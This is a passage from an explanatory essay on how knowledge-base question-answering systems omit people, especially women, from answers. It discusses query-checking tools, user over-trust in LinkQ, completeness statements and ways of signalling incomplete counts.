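| Find its winners | 229 people | 228 people | 229 people |
| Keep the 2018 winners | Ashkin, Mourou, Strickland | Ashkin, Mourou | Ashkin, Mourou |
| Count them | 3 | 2 | 2 |

If only the year is missing, Strickland still appears among the 229 winners in the intermediate results, and a user who looks for her can see which step removed her. If she has no item, the user sees 228 names and then two, with no sign of an error at either step.

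A user would notice the omission only if they knew that Strickland won, knew that three people shared the prize, or compared the names with a complete list from another source. Users who ask how many people won are unlikely to have this information.

Yao and colleagues wrote that future work should let users debug the knowledge base as well as the query. A programmer can already do this in a limited way, because VisKoP's engine is available separately and loads its data from a file. Adding Strickland to a private copy of that file would correct only the programmer's own answers.

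### Newer tools for checking queries

Recent tools let users check queries that general-purpose language models have written. *InteracSPARQL* (Jian, Dong and Özsu, 2025) describes one that explains each part of a SPARQL query in plain language. A fixed set of rules produces a literal explanation, and a language model then rewrites it to read more naturally. If the user objects to part of the explanation, the model changes the corresponding part of the query.

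In the main example, somebody asks for a television show that starred Rowan Atkinson, had four seasons and began in 1983. The language model GPT-4o wrote a query that used the wrong identifier for Atkinson and specified four episodes instead of four seasons, so it returned no results. After looking up the right identifiers, the system produced a correct query.

Jian and colleagues mostly tested the tool with a language model in place of the user. On one set of Wikidata questions, GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.39 out of 1. The tests may overstate that gain, because at least some of them stopped as soon as the query matched the correct one, which a real system couldn't do because it wouldn't have the correct query. Twenty people rated the explanations, but the researchers didn't test whether those people could use them to correct a query. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models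 probably write better first queries.

In *Q²Forge* (Taghzouti et al., 2025), a language model grades how well a query matches the question, from 0 to 10, and explains the grade. The user can then edit the query and ask for another grade.

Neither tool solves the problem of missing people. The query for the 2018 physics winners deserves a 10 whether or not Strickland has an item. Automatic repair could make things worse when a user asks about her by name. If she had no item, the correct query would find nothing, and a model that treated the empty result as a sign of a wrong identifier might replace her with another Strickland.

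### Do users act on warnings?

Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, tested how people check answers from LinkQ, a system in which a language model writes queries for Wikidata and other knowledge bases. LinkQ shows each query as text and as a diagram, and lists the names and descriptions of the items in the query. LinkQ answered about 78% of 120 test questions correctly, compared with about 28% for GPT-4 alone.

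The study had 14 participants, all with some experience of knowledge bases and language models. The researchers told them beforehand that LinkQ would sometimes be wrong, and showed them an example. Caution icons marked the text the language model had written. The researchers deliberately included tasks with questions that LinkQ tended to get wrong.

Participants still tended to trust LinkQ too much. Four accepted answers without checking them further. Those with little experience of knowledge bases never inspected a query before running it. The experts did, but they generally believed the result if the query had the structure they expected, even when the result was wrong. Some participants came up with reasons why an incorrect answer might be right.

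Everyone in the study saw the warnings, so the study can't establish whether people would have been even more trusting without them. It does show that experienced users can miss a mistake even when they know the system makes them.

A woman missing from the results would probably be harder to notice than the errors in this study, because the query would be correct and an expert who inspected it would be reassured. LinkQ's icons also warn about the language model's text, while Li and colleagues describe the knowledge base's data as "ground truth". Participants who distrusted language models said they trusted LinkQ more because its answers came from that data. Warning users about the text could therefore make them more confident in a list that leaves someone out.

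The participants' own checks had a similar weakness. Seven followed links from the results to read about the people listed, which can reveal a wrong name but not a missing one. Five looked up related facts in the same knowledge base. When a query returned nothing, some participants couldn't tell whether the data or the language model was at fault.

### Helping users judge a count

More specific evidence seems to help. In *Answering Count Questions with Structured Answers from Text*, Ghosh, Razniewski and Weikum (2022) showed 500 people answers to ten questions, such as how many languages Indonesia has. Half of the answers were wrong. Some people saw only a number, while others also saw examples of the things counted, related counts (such as the number of regional languages) or a passage containing the number.

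Ghosh and colleagues report how often people judged the counts correctly. Assuming that everybody either accepted or rejected each count, these are the acceptance rates:

| What people saw | Accepted a right count | Accepted a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 73% | 72% |
| Number and examples | 63% | 55% |
| Number and related counts | 78% | 60% |
| Number and text passage | 75% | 47% |
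| Everything | 88% | 55% |

People who saw only the number could barely tell correct counts from incorrect ones. Examples made people more suspicious of both correct and incorrect counts. The text passage was the most useful single addition, perhaps because it let people see what the source was counting.

The examples might have worked better if they had been more accurate. The system extracted them from web pages, and for a question about John Lennon's songs for the Beatles, its top two "songs" were "John Lennon's" and "Beatles". A list from a knowledge base would have fewer such errors, but it would still look complete if one woman were missing, so a sentence from an outside source that gives the total would probably be more useful.

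### Saying "at least"

A system can also make its answers more cautious without asking the user to check anything. If it finds two winners, it can answer "at least two". That answer is true even if Strickland is missing, as long as both people recorded as winners did win and neither appears twice.

"At least" doesn't work for every count. For instance, a count of Peace Prize winners without US citizenship could be too high, because it can include Americans whose citizenship is missing from Wikidata.

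Sometimes an outside fact also sets an upper limit on the number of answers. According to *Facts on the Nobel Prize in Physics*, no more than three people can share a prize. A system that found two winners for 2018 and applied this rule could answer "two or three", which would give the user a reason to look further.

Women's share of a category needs both limits, because omissions can push it either way. Suppose that *N* people belong in the category and that the knowledge base contains *K* of them, including *f* women. The lowest possible share assumes that all the missing people are men, and the highest assumes that they are all women:

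**f / N ≤ women's share ≤ (f + N − K) / N**

In the earlier example, the knowledge base had 740 of the 1,000 people in a category, 180 of them women. The program reported a share of 24.3%, but the data only show that the true share is between 18% and 44%. If the knowledge base had 950 of the people, 285 of them women, the range would narrow to between 28.5% and 33.5%. The calculation assumes that the knowledge base records the correct gender for everyone in it and that *N* is known, which is rare for professions.

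When a total has been published, a system can compare its own count with it. Razniewski and colleagues suggest having a program search for sentences that state how many people have won a prize. In July 2023, such a check could have shown that VisKoP had only 186 of the 221 physics laureates, and the system could have told users that it had 84% of them.

The two numbers have to be from the same date. A complete copy of Wikidata from the end of 2021 would contain 218 physics laureates, while *All Nobel Prizes in Physics* lists 229 through 2025. Comparing them would make the older copy seem to be missing 11 people, who had not yet won when it was made. This is one reason to show the date of the data beside an answer.

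Totals taken automatically from the web can also be wrong. Ghosh and colleagues' system produced correct counts for only about 38% of their main set of questions, by a lenient measure. A program that relied on these counts would raise many false alarms.

### Recording which lists are complete

"At least" becomes tiresome if a system adds it to every count, even the number of countries in the European Union. The system needs information about which lists are complete to omit the phrase safely.

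*Enabling Fine-grained RDF Data Completeness Assessment*, by Darari, Razniewski and colleagues, presents a way to record which parts of a knowledge base are complete. Editors mark those parts with completeness statements, and a program then works out whether the statements guarantee that an answer is complete.

Their example is an imaginary space mission, Apollo 99. The knowledge base lists two crew members, Tony and Ted, and records that Tony has a child called Toby. A user asks for the crew members and their children, and the query returns one pair, Tony and Toby. By itself, this result could be incomplete in three ways: an unlisted crew member could have a child, Tony could have another child, or Ted could have one.

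Now suppose that editors have marked three lists as complete: the crew of Apollo 99, Tony's children and Ted's children. The program checks the answer like this:

1. The crew list is complete, so the program only has to consider Tony and Ted.
2. Ted's list of children is complete and empty, so he has no children and can't add anything to the answer.
3. Tony's list of children is complete and contains only Toby.

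Nothing can be missing from the answer, so the system can tell the user that it is complete. The system needs all three statements to do this.

The method also makes it safer to answer "no" when a query finds nothing. *Bridging the Semantic Gap between RDF and SPARQL using Completeness Statements* (2014) distinguishes certain answers, which hold however the gaps in the data are filled, from possible answers, which hold for at least one way of filling them. Marking a list as complete rules out some ways of filling the gaps, so a system can answer a definite "no" where it would otherwise have to answer "unknown".

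The version that Darari and colleagues built for Wikidata doesn't suit most questions about groups of people. To keep it simple and fast, they allowed only statements about one property of one item, such as Tony's children. This works for the crew of Apollo 11, because the mission's item lists them. But Wikidata records occupations on each person's own item, so an editor can mark one chemist's occupations as complete but not the list of chemists. The same problem affects prizes, unless the prize's item lists its winners. A system for finding missing women would need statements about whole groups, which the general method allows.

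Someone also has to add the completeness statements. Darari, Prasojo and colleagues reported in *COOL-WD* that their tool had collected more than 10,000 of them when Wikidata had over 26 million entities, or about one for every 2,600. Statements can also be wrong or go out of date. For example, an editor who marked the list of physics laureates as complete in September 2018 would have been wrong a month later. The tool can therefore store who made each statement, when and from what source.

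A program can do some of this work by estimating which lists are complete. Razniewski and colleagues describe a method that combines several clues, such as whether an item's subject is popular and whether the number of recorded values has stopped changing. It was accurate for nine of the ten properties tested, but not for spouses. These clues could be misleading for women whom editors neglect, whose lists may have stopped changing because nobody is working on them. The method also checks only facts about people who already have items, so it can't detect people who are missing from Wikidata.

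### Asking which question the user meant

Some wrong answers about sportswomen occur because a system treats a question as being about men, as when search engines named Cristiano Ronaldo instead of Christine Sinclair. A system can avoid this by asking whether the user means men, women or both.

LinkQ could clarify gender with users before it writes a query, since its language model already exchanges messages with them about unclear questions. But the model also determines when a question is clear enough, so gender will come up only if the model detects the ambiguity. Li and colleagues also observed that participants mostly asked a series of direct questions, even in open-ended tasks, instead of refining a broad question with the model.

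One of the study's tasks shows how easily people can overlook the ambiguity. Participants had to find the birthplace of the 2019 Wimbledon winner. LinkQ named Novak Djokovic, and some participants checked his record to make sure he had won. He had, but Simona Halep won the women's title that year. The paper describes the task both with and without the word "men's", so LinkQ's answer may have been complete. If the word was missing from the question, checking Djokovic's record would have confirmed an incomplete answer.

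A more dependable method would be to run the query three times, for men, for women and for everybody. If the results differ, the system can show them with labels. This doesn't rely on a language model to detect that the question is ambiguous, and the user doesn't have to answer a follow-up question. It would correct the Ronaldo error, but only because Sinclair is in the data.

### Correcting the database

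A user who notices that a woman is missing from an answer can add her to Wikidata, but the correction may take a long time to reach the system that made the mistake. VisKoP's users would have to wait for its builders to make a new copy of Wikidata, and she would also need a Wikipedia page to be included in it.

Corrections don't always last. Radstok and colleagues report that in July 2018 the search assistants of Google and Apple wrongly told users that the comic-book writer Stan Lee had died. The likely source was a Wikidata editor's program, which had copied the claim from Wikipedia in late June. Other editors removed the claim, but an edit war followed, and the page was locked for a time.

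The same editor's program caused Google to show Omar Khadr, a former Guantanamo Bay detainee, in results for "Canadian soldiers". The error came back twice after people fixed it, and Google eventually corrected its own data by hand.

Both mistakes were false claims about well-known men, and news outlets reported them within days or weeks. A chemist missing from the results is much less likely to attract attention, because they contain nothing false to complain about. Reporting tools like the one from Correct the Internet work best when the user already knows the right answer.

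Other tools can show gaps before anyone complains. Radstok and colleagues describe ProWD, which compares how fully Wikidata describes different groups. For example, a user could check how often Wikidata records the education of male German computer scientists and of female Indonesian ones. Such comparisons can reveal missing statements, but they can't count women who have no Wikidata item. Radstok and colleagues argue that people who know a subject should use such tools to decide which imbalances matter.

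### Who does the work

VisKoP leaves correction to the person asking the question. If 1,000 people asked the same misread question and each spent the study's average of 110.7 seconds on it, the total would be about 31 hours. Yao and colleagues don't describe a way for one user's correction to help the next user. A system that saved corrected queries for its builders to review could avoid much of this repetition.

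The work of correcting omissions would fall unevenly on users. Those who already know a woman's work, such as her colleagues or specialists in her field, are the most likely to notice that she is missing. They would have to correct the record without pay, while users who don't know of her would accept the incomplete answer.

System builders can do more of this work than they usually do. They know when they copied the data and which people their filter removed, which ordinary users can't work out from an answer. For the physics question, VisKoP could have displayed "At least 186 people. This count includes only people with a Wikipedia page and may be out of date." Adding the date of the copy would have made the notice even more useful, and VisKoP's builders would have had to write the wording only once.
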